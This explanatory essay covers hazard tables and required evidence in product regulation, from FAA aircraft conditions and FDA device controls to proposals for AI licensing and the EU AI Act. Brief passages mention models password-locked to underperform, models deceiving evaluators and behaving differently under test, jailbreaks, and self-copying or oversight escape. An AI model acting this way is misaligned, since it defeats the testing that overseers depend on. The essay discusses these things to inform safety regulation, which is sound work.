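# Listing AI hazards in regulation and naming the evidence required for each

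## What it means to pair each hazard with required evidence

A hazard table lists a product's hazards and, for each one, the evidence its maker must produce to show that the hazard is under control. Regulators of dangerous products have long worked from such lists. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models, points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies thousands of specific conditions to large passenger aircraft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets "special controls", which are extra requirements written for one type of medical device at a time. In 2023, more people called for a similar system for the most capable AI models, in which a developer would have to show a regulator through tests that a model was safe before releasing it. Whether such a system can work depends a good deal on whether anyone can list the hazards and the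 evidence required for each.

### The parts of a hazard table

In a passenger aircraft, a cabin that goes dark after a crash landing is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm. The harm is injury or death to people who cannot find the exits. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. Emergency lights with their own energy supply are the control, the measure that reduces the risk. The American rule quoted in *Certified Safe* requires the supply to keep each light at the required brightness for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a test can provide evidence that it does. Some risk remains even then, because the evacuation may take twelve minutes or the impact may crush the lamp.

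The test measures how many minutes the light lasts rather than how many lives it saves. It relies on an earlier judgement that ten minutes was enough. Much of the method's appeal is that experts only have to argue about the threshold once, and a technician with a stopwatch can then settle each case.

A working table has five parts.

| Part | What it settles | For the emergency light |
|---|---|---|
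| The list | Which hazards count | A dark cabin after an emergency landing |
| The evidence | What the maker must produce for each hazard | A timed test of the energy supply |
| The pass mark | What result is good enough | The required brightness for at least ten minutes |
| The checker | Who decides that the evidence is genuine and sufficient | The FAA, which verifies the maker's tests |
| The change rule | What happens when the product changes | Whether a new battery means a new test |

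A gap in any part of a list of hazards and required evidence can make the rest ineffective. In 1937 the laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, cleared a new liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The company shipped 633 crates. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze compound, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

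Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, came close to asking for a full hazard table when he testified to the US Senate in 2023. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints his answer. Altman wanted a licensing agency, "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", and independent experts to say whether a model met stated thresholds. His example of a hazard was a model that can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He offered no numbers and left out the change rule. The missing rule is a serious omission for AI because developers update AI systems often, while a drug is a fixed object, as AI Now Institute observes. *Certified Safe* also considers substitution, in which a company wins approval for one model and releases another.

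### What evidence about a model can support

The only thing to prove about the emergency light is that it stays on, but a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon could try to prove any of three quite different things.

The developer may claim inability, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to give real help. Testers support this claim through elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do, and showing that even this falls short. Inability is the most reassuring claim because it holds no matter who has the model, including a thief. But it is only as reliable as the elicitation. *Certified Safe* cites research on "password-locked" models, which perform like weaker ones until someone enters a secret phrase, so a dishonest developer could submit a model made to underperform. Even for an honest developer, the claim tends to get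 harder to make as models improve.

A developer whose model does have the ability can claim instead that safeguards stop people from using that ability. Safeguards include filters on questions and answers, limits on who gets access, and protection against theft. The natural evidence is a record of skilled people trying to break them. According to *Certified Safe*, researchers in 2024 were publishing new "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, every month. Requiring zero successful attacks would fail almost every model, so a realistic pass mark would probably be a minimum amount of effort that an attack must take. The claim also covers only the copies that the developer controls. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, amount to a single computer file, and anyone who steals that file gets the model without the filters.

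The remaining claim, about propensity, is that the model will not do the harm of its own accord. This matters most for models that act with little supervision, for instance by running software or using the internet. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in a letter to the US Senate that many other groups signed, cited recent incidents of models "escaping human oversight". Evidence about propensity has to come from watching what a model does across many situations. The light's battery drains at the same rate whether or not an inspector is in the room, but a model may act differently when it is being tested. *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which language models of the kind behind ordinary chatbots deceived the people evaluating them, so good conduct during a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

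Results for one claim do not carry over to another. If a model refuses a thousand requests for help with a pathogen, the developer has learned something about its safeguards, but not whether the model has the knowledge to help. A table that lists "biological weapons" and requires "testing" does not specify which claim the developer must prove, and a developer will understandably pick the easiest.

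### A product with no single intended use

*Certified Safe* uses "frontier AI" for any model that is generally capable and performs near the state of the art. General capability is the more important condition. Developers train a generally capable model on broad data, and they or their customers can then adapt it to many tasks. Researchers call this a foundation model, and the term in European law is general-purpose model. The same model may answer a nurse's question about dosage, write payroll software and plan a chemistry experiment.

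Most product testing relies on intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers the product. When the FDA reviews a drug, its staff and the company agree on "end points", measures of success for the particular disease. The disease determines what to measure and which side effects are worth tolerating. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, and AI Now Institute concludes that such a model is difficult to evaluate because nobody knows the full range of its uses. It also concludes that the FDA's approach fits better further along the supply chain, where a company has built an application for a particular job.

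*Certified Safe* tries to recover some of what intended use provides by sorting models according to where they will be deployed. Requirements would differ for models that only trusted employees can use, models the public can query, openly released models, and models for military use. This helps narrow down who can reach a model, but not what they will ask it to do. The hazards on the list therefore have to be based on what the model can do, which even its developer may not fully know when training ends.

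Regulators must also decide which models to cover. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, they have used training computation as a proxy. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. This proxy quickly becomes less accurate. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It also cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities found at that threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the threshold stays fixed, developers can train equally capable models with too little computation to be covered, while cheaper chips allow many more developers to exceed it.

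### Law, standard or company policy

Who can change the table of hazards and required evidence depends on where it is written. The rule about emergency lights is in federal regulations, so it binds every manufacturer and no manufacturer can weaken it. A table can also be part of a technical standard, where a committee of specialists sets the tests and the numbers, and a law refers to that document. If the table is in a developer's own policy, the company chooses the hazards and the tests and can change both.

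The best argument for keeping the details out of legislation is that they would quickly go out of date. *Certified Safe* notes that nearly all benchmarks for frontier models become useless within a few years because models start to get almost everything right. If a legislature tied a pass mark to one of them, the mark would soon mean very little. The proposal suggests that early requirements lean towards broad principles and become more exact as regulators gain experience. AI regulators could copy aviation, where the regulations contain the requirement and the FAA issues separate guidance on how a manufacturer can show that it complies.

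Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois instead rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws require a company to have something like a table of hazards and evidence, but leave most of the contents to the company. The coalition behind the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this. It wants government, rather than companies, to set binding standards, and it wants independent audits to be mandatory. The coalition is right about incentives, since a developer that sets its own requirements and judges whether it has met them has little reason to make them demanding. But many of the people with the expertise to write better requirements work for the developers.

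### The proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of regulating AI as the FDA regulates drugs goes back at least to 2017, when the legal scholar Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms". Tutt compared complex drugs to algorithms whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Three longer treatments followed in 2024. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell wrote "An FDA for AI?". The AI Now Institute's report takes no position on whether to create a new agency. *Certified Safe* supports approval by a new or existing regulator and sets out how the process would work.

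Under that last plan, a developer would apply to a federal agency before training any model above a computation threshold, predicting what the model will be able to do and describing the security around it. During training, the agency would lead the writing of a "certification basis", in effect a hazard table for that one model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each line. One line might require a sufficiently low rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias. If checks during training suggested that the finished model could navigate the internet by itself, the agency could add a line about that. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would verify them. The developer could release the model only if it met every line, and only under stated conditions.

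The main argument for requiring approval before sale is that the manufacturer then has to find out whether its product is dangerous, at the point when it has most reason to cooperate, because it cannot earn anything from the product until the regulator agrees. AI Now Institute describes American practice in 2024 as mostly retrospective. An agency may investigate after a journalist, a researcher or a whistleblower exposes some harm. Approval also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the AI Now project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. *Certified Safe* adds that frontier training costs so much that a regulator would have few applications to read.

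Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing a recipe for technological stagnation. The more damaging objection is that nobody can write a complete list, which *Certified Safe* treats as perhaps the greatest threat to its plan. Frontier AI has only a few years of accidents to learn from, compared with decades in aviation and medicine. Carpenter and Ezell, in a passage the proposal quotes, say AI is a poor match for "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval normally operates. They also warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that no future harm will be much worse than the worst so far. Even a good list may not make a product safe, since two hazards that look controlled on their own can combine into a failure that neither entry covers. *Certified Safe* does not attempt a list, explaining in a footnote that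 a sufficient one would probably be longer than the whole document.

This objection is strong against a certificate that means "safe" but weaker against one that means "passed these tests", because a partial list can still stop the harms on it. A single toxicity test would have kept Massengill's medicine off the market, whatever else the company had failed to consider. But customers and politicians will tend to read any government certificate as meaning "safe", and *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of assurance.

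By July 2024 the AI Now Institute considered approval before release "a distant prospect" in the United States. The idea returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about AI-assisted hacking. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted. The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) highlights a clause stating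 that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The government nevertheless began to influence releases. OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the order might have created an FDA for AI in practice. It complained that nobody knew what had made the affected models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore know who checks the models, but they cannot read the list of hazards, the tests or the pass marks.

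Proposals for a public version have kept coming. In October, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, had called for such a system. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies and national laboratories define AI hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The levels borrow from the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and each would come with required safeguards. The plan would also place federal examiners inside the companies, but it doesn't specify what test results a developer must achieve, so the examiners would still have to decide what counts as proof.

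## How US regulators of medical devices and aircraft tie each risk to a test

The FDA has had to decide what counts as proof for many AI products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FAA has a similar job when an aircraft includes something that existing rules do not cover. Both agencies write extra requirements for the new product and tie them to named risks. This works fairly well for narrow medical AI, but it once failed badly in aviation, when a battery caught fire on a new airliner more than five years after the FAA had named the hazard.

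### Device classes and the De Novo route

Every maker of medical devices must follow the FDA's general controls, which include registering with the agency, running a quality system and reporting adverse events. Many low-risk devices (class I) need little more. High-risk devices (class III) generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to develop clinical evidence about that particular product. The FDA has put most AI devices in class II, which is for moderate risk.

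The statute (published on GovInfo) sets two conditions for class II. General controls must be too weak to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and there must be "sufficient information to establish special controls" that do give it. A moderate-risk device therefore does not qualify if too little is known about it to write those controls.

Special controls can include performance standards, surveillance after sale, patient registries and guidelines. Until 1990 the law provided only for a performance standard, according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile. Congress then replaced that term with the broader "special controls". A class II requirement therefore does not have to contain a number.

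FDA guidance explains that a new type of device starts in class III, whatever its risk, because there is no earlier device to compare it with. The De Novo route lets devices of low or moderate risk leave that class. The company sends the FDA evidence about its device and asks for a classification. If the agency agrees that general and special controls would be enough, it issues an order that defines a new device type, lists the risks to health and sets the special controls.

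Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), other makers can then take an easier path, premarket notification, usually called a 510(k). They must show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The consultancy Innolitics notes in *De Novo Requests for Diagnostic Devices* that the later product must also meet the same special controls. It counts 47 De Novo requests in 2024, against 3,083 510(k) submissions. The FDA therefore rarely has to write a new table and can reuse each one for every later device of the type.

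### The table for IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and a common cause of blindness in working-age adults. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR is software that lets a primary care clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs both eyes with one model of camera, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy or whether the pictures are too poor to judge. No doctor has to interpret the images. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

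The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, contains a table with three rows. In simpler words, it reads as follows.

| Risk to health | What the FDA requires |
|---|---|
| The device reports disease in a healthy patient, who then has unnecessary procedures | Clinical testing; software checks and a hazard analysis; a protocol for technical changes |
| The device misses disease, which delays further examination or treatment | All of the above, plus labelling |
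| The operator takes pictures that are not good enough to analyse | Labelling; training; a test of whether trained users can operate the device |

The right-hand column mixes evidence with controls. A clinical trial measures how often the device misses disease, while a label or a training course may make a mistake less likely or less harmful. The special controls give the details of these entries. The maker must test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it, report its accuracy with confidence intervals, measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera, and test whether its training programme works.

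The two most important measures of accuracy are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device flags, so it measures the risk in the false-negative row. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the device clears, and the FDA uses it to estimate how many patients will get a needless referral.

### What it took to pass

The company, IDx, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course and then ran the device. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those pictures by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. IDx paid for the trial, and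 the FDA advised on its design, endpoints and statistics. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

Of the 819 participants with usable results from both the device and the experts, 198 had the disease. IDx-DR flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%. It also flagged 37 of the 38 people whose condition needed immediate follow-up.

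Abràmoff and colleagues explain in their methods section that the trial would succeed if it ruled out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%, with a 2.5% chance of error allowed on each. The FDA's summary gives higher performance thresholds, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which most readers would take to be the pass marks. These were the alternative hypotheses, which the researchers used to work out how many patients they needed. However, the paper's abstract also presents them as endpoints that the system exceeded.

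A sample of 198 patients can only give an estimate of sensitivity. The FDA's summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could easily be below 85%.

Some patients are also missing. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 73 dropped out of the main analysis because the experts could not grade their pictures or the device did not produce a result. They were not a random group. Nearly half had clouded lenses or lenses that the experts could not grade, compared with about a tenth of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore calculated a worst case, in which every patient without an expert grade counts against the device. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. (The published trial counts 40 such patients and the FDA's summary 35, though both give the same 80.7%.)

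Whether IDx-DR passed depends on which rule one applies.

| Possible pass mark for sensitivity | Figure to compare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score of at least 85% | 87.4% | Pass |
| Confidence that the true figure is at least 75% (the trial's rule) | Lower bound of 81.9% | Pass |
| The trial's rule, with ungraded patients counted against the device | Lower bound of 76.7% | Pass |
| Observed score of at least 85%, with ungraded patients counted against the device | 80.7% | Fail |
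| Confidence that the true figure is at least 85% | Lower bound of 81.9% | Fail |

I don't think this shows that the FDA made a mistake. Earlier studies measured eye doctors against the same grading standard and found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, so a device that just reached 75% would still have beaten them. The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly and that patients return for repeat screening. The clinic therefore has another chance to find a case the device missed, which makes a miss rate of about one in eight tolerable. A regulator could not use such a pass mark for a hazard that does irreversible harm the first time it occurs.

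The test conditions mattered as much as the score. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to better reference pictures, novice photographers and a less selective group of patients. If the FDA had asked only for "testing", IDx could have submitted the 97% result. The special controls prevent this by requiring data collected under the anticipated conditions of use.

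For the operator row, IDx set out to show that newly trained staff could get adequate pictures from at least 80% of patients. The staff did so for 96%, although nearly a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils. In a smaller study, three operators with two cameras took ten sets of pictures of each of 24 people. The software gave the same answer in 99.6% of the usable sets.

The special controls apply the same list of risks and kinds of evidence to later devices, but they include none of these percentages. A company with a rival product has to measure and report sensitivity, but the regulation does not say how high it must be. That is open to negotiation, and FDA reviewers judge it case by case, partly by comparing the product with the earlier device. Makers have continued to run substantial trials. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes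 how the successor company to IDx tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera in a new study at eight sites in 2023, again with FDA advice on the endpoints. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a competing system for the same condition, with more than 1,200 patients.

### The same form in 2025

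In May 2025 the FDA used this form for software with a harder task. Clairity's Allix5 estimates from a mammogram how likely a patient is to develop breast cancer within five years. The order, which Innolitics' *Allix5* reproduces, pairs several risks with measures. The software may give a wrong estimate, which could lead to needless imaging or preventive treatment, or leave a patient without care. Its output may vary with the equipment. Doctors may rely on it too much, and patients may mistake a low risk for no risk and skip screening.

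To address the risk of wrong or inconsistent estimates, the FDA requires clinical testing, software checks, labelling and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. The FDA also lists patients misunderstanding the score as a risk to health, but for that risk it requires only labelling and monitoring, so a maker doesn't have to show before sale that patients understand the score.

Clairity tested the software on 77,511 past examinations of 44,112 patients. One measure was the AUC, the probability that the software gives a higher score to a patient who develops cancer than to one who does not. Guessing would produce 0.5. Allix5 scored 0.70, against a goal of 0.64. As with IDx-DR, the special controls don't set the goal. They require the maker to justify its goals clinically and to report results for important subgroups. Clairity did not demonstrate that the software works for patients with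 breast implants.

### Why intended use makes this possible

IDx-DR does one task and can give only three answers. The maker can count the device's errors by comparing its answer for each patient with an expert grade, and the FDA can say how each kind of error affects a patient.

The table also leaves out hazards that fall outside the device's intended use. Eleven people in the IDx-DR trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 participants might have had glaucoma and gone home without a referral. The FDA required a warning that the device is not for finding other diseases, but it did not add a row for glaucoma or ask for a trial. The label includes a statement for patients that the device does not screen for glaucoma. Relying on a warning is reasonable for a product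 that doctors use for one purpose, on patients already diagnosed with diabetes. It would be much less convincing for a chatbot, because users can ask about any symptom and a warning does not stop the model from answering.

As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March it had given "breakthrough" status, which brings priority in review, to a patient app from RecovryAI. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), an article in the medical journal JAMA, calls for special ways to evaluate large language models.

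### Updates, and performance after sale

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally need a new submission, which is awkward for software that improves with more data. To deal with this, IDx agreed on a protocol specifying how large a technical change must be before the company has to file a new 510(k).

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a statutory basis in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

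This is probably the most useful part of the device system for AI developers, but it only works if they know the changes in advance. The maker of a retinal screening tool can say that it will retrain the software on more pictures and repeat the same accuracy test. The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot say which new abilities the next round of training will add, and a regulator would most want to review those changes.

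A change plan also doesn't address a device that stays the same while the patients or equipment around it change. A trial at ten sites is decent evidence about those sites, but it becomes weaker as the device spreads to others. The special controls for IDx-DR include no monitoring after sale, while those for Allix5 require the maker to look for changes in performance, find their causes and tell users how well the device currently works. The JAMA article recommends making repeated local monitoring central to medical AI, and in September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure performance in real clinics.

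However, the Congressional Research Service reports that exempting several types of AI radiology device from premarket notification had been under consideration. The special controls, the list of risks, the required evidence and the rule on changes would still apply, but no FDA reviewer would check the evidence before sale, when a check is most useful.

### Special conditions for new aircraft technology

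The FAA writes special conditions when an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature" that its regulations do not adequately cover. The conditions must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. Each set of conditions applies to one aircraft model, whereas the FDA's special controls apply to a whole type of device. However, the FAA often reuses wording from earlier conditions.

Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on its new 787. The rules for aircraft batteries dated from 1965, with additions in the 1970s for nickel-cadmium batteries. In *Special Conditions* (2007), the FAA drew on the experience of phone and electric car makers to name three problems: overcharging, excessive discharging and flammable components. It was particularly concerned about thermal runaway, in which a battery cell heats itself faster than it can cool.

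The FAA set nine conditions. One required the design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Others dealt with toxic gases, leaking fluids, the heat from a short circuit and control of the charging rate. The conditions describe outcomes without specifying tests. Boeing had to propose how it would demonstrate each outcome, and the FAA had to approve the proposal.

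The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The agency made no changes, replying that its "rigid requirements" were intended to prevent such fires.

### The 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston after the passengers had left. A mechanic found flames at a battery in the rear equipment bay and could not put them out with an extinguisher. It took about 80 minutes from the call to the airport's firefighters to remove the battery, and one firefighter suffered a minor burn. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed during an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet.

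*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, traces the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. The cell went into thermal runaway, and the heat spread to the others. The FAA had named this hazard in its conditions, and Boeing had analysed it. Boeing predicted that a cell would vent (release hot gas or fluid) about once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right and failures were independent, the chance of two or more in that time would have been roughly 1 in 74,000.

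The prediction came from the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa. It had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial equipment, none of which had failed, and it used statistical methods to estimate a failure rate from that record. The NTSB accepts that this was normal industry practice, but it found no documented comparison between conditions in industrial equipment and those on an aircraft, where, for example, cells go through repeated changes of altitude.

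Boeing also assumed that a short circuit would affect only one cell and would not start a fire. This assumption rested largely on a single test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery. Smoke came out, and the neighbouring cells became hotter but did not vent. GS Yuasa ran the test at the usual temperature of the equipment bay, well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C. It used an early version of the battery and left the case ungrounded, whereas Boeing would ground it on the aircraft. After the fires, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

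| Nail test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10 to 15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes, to several cells |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes, to several cells |
| NTSB and Underwriters Laboratories | 70°C | No | Yes, to all cells |

A handful of tests cannot precisely separate the effects of heat and grounding, but they show that GS Yuasa had chosen conditions in which the battery behaved well. Weak elicitation can similarly make an AI model look safer than it is.

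The nail test was not part of the formal certification, which tested overcharging, excessive discharging and external short circuits. None of the official tests drove a cell into thermal runaway, and the FAA's engineers did not ask for one that would. According to the NTSB, one likely reason was that no certification document linked each special condition to the assumptions behind it and the test that would show compliance. A table with one row per condition might have exposed the gap, because the row for thermal runaway would have had no suitable test.

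Responsibility for checking the battery was also divided. Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design the power conversion system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa to make the battery. The FAA delegated some of the review to Boeing employees. Neither they nor the FAA's own engineers noticed that the safety assessment left out the worst effects of a short circuit. A joint review by the FAA and Boeing concluded in 2014 that the 787 "was soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety, but the NTSB's account is much more persuasive about the original battery.

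### Designing for a failure that nobody can rule out

Investigators never established what had caused the short circuits. The French accident investigation bureau stressed this in its comments on the NTSB report, and FlightGlobal's *JTSB fails to pinpoint cause* reports a similar outcome for the Japanese inquiry. Boeing could not simply remove the cause, so it also limited the consequences. It added insulation between the cells, enclosed the battery in a steel box and fitted a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA let the 787 fly again in April 2013 with these changes.

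The FAA's later conditions show the same shift in thinking. In April 2026 it issued conditions for small non-rechargeable lithium batteries in the underwater locator beacons of Boeing 757s. In *Special Conditions* (2026), the FAA refers to the "unanticipated failure modes" of 2013 and accepts that some batteries will fail for reasons beyond the designer's control. Several of the conditions therefore protect the aircraft and its occupants after a failure. Yet the rule against self-sustaining increases in temperature or pressure has almost the same wording as in 2007, and comparing only the 2007 and 2026 requirements would miss most of what the FAA had learned.

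The NTSB recommended that manufacturers force one battery cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and under the conditions that produce the most severe result. They would then have to show that the installation contains the fire, gas and debris. The FAA replied in 2014 that it was working on an industry standard with a test of this kind. Such a test does not depend on an estimate of how often a cell will fail, which Boeing and GS Yuasa had got badly wrong.

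## EU conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, treats "high-risk" AI systems much as the FAA treated Boeing's battery, when it specified what the battery must never do and let Boeing propose the tests. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the law. The EU has long regulated toys and medical devices this way. The law sets what a product must achieve, and technical standards are supposed to explain how a company can show that it does, but most of the standards for AI are unfinished.

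### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on either EU product laws or a list of uses. Annex I lists the product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires third-party conformity assessment. The retinal screening software IDx-DR would probably qualify as a medical device. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under this annex because employers use it in hiring, although no product safety law covers it.

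Classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider therefore has considerable influence over whether the rules apply. It can also conclude that a system in one of the Annex III areas poses no significant risk. It must then register the system in an EU database and document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see.

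*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route in July 2026. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The regulation also took machinery out of the AI Act's main procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, must instead add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

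### The requirements in Articles 8 to 15

Article 8 requires the provider to comply with Articles 9 to 15. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, summarises their subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The right-hand column below lists what a provider of hiring software would still have to work out.

| Article | Requirement | An open question for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
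| 9 | Risk management | Which harms to look for, and what test result is good enough |
| 10 | Data quality and governance | Which groups of applicants the data must represent |
| 11 | Technical documentation | How to show that the other answers are adequate |
| 12 | Logging | Which events an investigator would need to reconstruct |
| 13 | Transparency | Which weaknesses the employer needs to know about |
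| 14 | Human oversight | When a recruiter should review or overrule a ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | How often the ranking may be wrong |

Most of these requirements describe properties that any decent system should have, whereas the FDA's special controls start from a particular harm, such as a missed case of eye disease. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus names risks that the requirements address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. But these categories are so broad that each provider has to work out what they mean for its own product.

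Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for identifying a system's hazards, both in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). This stops the provider from setting the pass mark after seeing the results, but the provider still chooses the pass mark itself.

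A provider testing whether its hiring software shortlists women as often as equally qualified men might require the rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men, while a competitor requires 90%. If each product shortlists 60 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, the ratio is 83%, so the same result passes at the first company and fails at the second. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 61% to 115%, so a provider would have to test many more applicants to be confident that the true ratio is above 80%. By contrast, the makers of IDx-DR had to discuss such choices with the FDA.

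### From the technical file to the CE mark

The provider records the system's design, tests and results in a technical file. Under Article 11, the file must be clear enough for an authority or an outside assessor to judge whether the system complies, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) recommends that standards require providers to trace each hazard to a control, and each control to the work that verifies it. A file organised this way would be close to a hazard table. It would also provide the kind of link between requirement and test that the NTSB could not find for the 787 battery.

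Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Article 43 (European Commission, *Article 43*) and the changes in the Digital Omnibus determine who must check the procedures and the file.

| Type of system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, apart from biometrics | The provider, under Annex VI |
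| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | An outside body, under Annex VII |
| Annex I products | Whoever the product law requires |

An Annex I manufacturer can check its own product only if the product law offers that option and the harmonised standards it has applied also cover all the AI requirements. For both biometrics and products, "common specifications" that the Commission adopts can take the place of missing standards.

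A company that sells hiring software assesses its own compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality system meets Article 17, checks its technical file against the requirements, and confirms that its design process matches the file. Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before the product goes on sale.

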